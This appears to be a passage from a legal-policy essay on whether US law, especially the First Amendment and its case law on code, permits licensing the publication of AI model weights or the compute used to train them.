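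A better version would judge people by what they could reasonably have found out while they had control. The nonprofit and the university would then each be responsible for skipping an obvious test, but not for every crime someone later committed with the model. This is close to the reasonable-care duty in S.B. 1047.

Fault-based liability does not cover harm that happens even though everyone was careful. A legislature could let the victim bear the loss or make developers pay regardless of fault, which a nonprofit with $40 million in revenue might not be able to afford. Neither option is adequate for harms too large for anyone to compensate. The best argument for requiring a licence before publication is that such harms are possible and nobody controls all the copies afterwards.

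### What US courts have decided about code

In the United States, a licensing requirement for publishing weights also raises a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. Whether the requirement is a prior restraint depends first on whether publishing weights is speech. No court decision described here answers that question, but several address computer code.

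In the best-known case, *Bernstein*, a Berkeley doctoral student named Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused for both his code and the paper describing it. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour, holding that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore influential but not binding.

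In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended this reasoning to object code, the machine-readable form, when programmers use it to communicate with each other. Although the court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech, it upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

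The newest ruling, from the Third Circuit in February 2026, concerns a company that publishes files for printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Circuit Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment covers code only when its particular use communicates ideas, and doesn't cover "purely functional code". Under the ruling, courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates.

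The company lost because its complaint didn't describe its files in enough detail, and it had turned down a chance to add more. The court never decided whether the files were speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggested that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expressiveness (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

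### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't understand a model's billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with a computer. People do learn from weights, but Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that a padlock isn't speech, even though taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works.

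Mark and Scher (2025), who work for AI safety organisations and support restrictions on dangerous models, reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to object code. They rely too heavily on *Bernstein* in saying that the court declined to protect object code. As Krause notes, that court expressed no opinion on the question, and *Corley* is more favourable to object code.

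On the other side, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Defenders of publication can also point out that for researchers who study activations and edit individual layers, the weights are the object of scientific discussion, much as Snuffle was for cryptographers.

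Some of the dispute is over whether a model's output is protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not convinced that a language model's words are speech. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and that protecting them would threaten safety laws. The lawyer Preston Byrne calls the user of a language model both speaker and listener.

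Even if Byrne is right about using a model, people may not have a right to its weights. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using the model, but notes that most people use models through a company's servers. He also accepts that someone who publishes weights to protest regulation might have a claim, though the government could still win if its rule served an important purpose unrelated to the message.

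Courts will probably treat most weights as functional, but the nonprofit has a better case for expression than a company launching a product. If it published the weights with a paper, so that scientists could examine how the model works, several of the Third Circuit's factors would favor it. The university's programming tutor would be harder to defend as expression, even though nearly all of its training is the same as that of the nonprofit's model.

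### Permission to publish and permission to compute

If weights are speech, the legality of a licence depends largely on how it works. Mark and Scher treat a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They call a licence for releasing models an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to be more lenient towards it because it would include procedural safeguards.

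Those safeguards could greatly change the licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor had to prove its case, and the court had to decide promptly. Under a model licence built this way, the nonprofit wouldn't have to prove that its model was safe, and it could publish if the regulator did nothing before the deadline. That is more like a veto with a time limit than the licence in the Center for AI Policy's bill, which required the applicant to make the case for approval.

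The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does, as in *Corley*, so a more lenient test should apply. This argument is good for a model that can break into networks by itself. It is weaker for a model that is dangerous because it explains how to make a pathogen, since the government's concern is then what the model tells people. A licence that also held back the nonprofit's paper or training code would be much harder to defend.

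Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for them. A mid-2026 Supreme Court ruling strengthens his case. According to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the Court held that the president can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The head of a licensing agency might therefore face political pressure to refuse a permit, so applicants would need clear criteria and quick access to a court.

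The nonprofit would have a weaker claim against a compute licence. Mark and Scher treat hardware as outside the First Amendment, and renting chips doesn't communicate anything. But the government can restrict speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, partly because an exemption left a few large papers paying most of it. A permit needed only for training language models would be more vulnerable to this argument than one that also covered weather simulations of the same size. The government could reply that Minnesota only wanted revenue, whereas a compute licence is meant to prevent disasters.

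A company licence could also be vulnerable under *Minneapolis Star* because it singles out a few large publishers. If it requires permission to publish weights, it still raises the prior-restraint problem, even if it is based on the developer's revenue. Rules on protecting weights from theft are safer because they don't stop a company from saying anything. Duties to publish information are less safe because, as a Lawfare article explains, making a company speak also triggers First Amendment scrutiny. Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says free-speech law is part of why he prefers to regulate companies instead of models.

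Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect speakers outside US jurisdiction, such as foreign developers. Americans who wanted a foreign model might still have a claim, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda.

A court victory for open weights could also backfire. Mowshowitz predicts that if judges stopped the government from controlling how people use models, the government would try to stop developers from training the most advanced models or keep people from getting access to them. The nonprofit might then be denied the compute licence it needs to train its model, even after winning the right to publish it.
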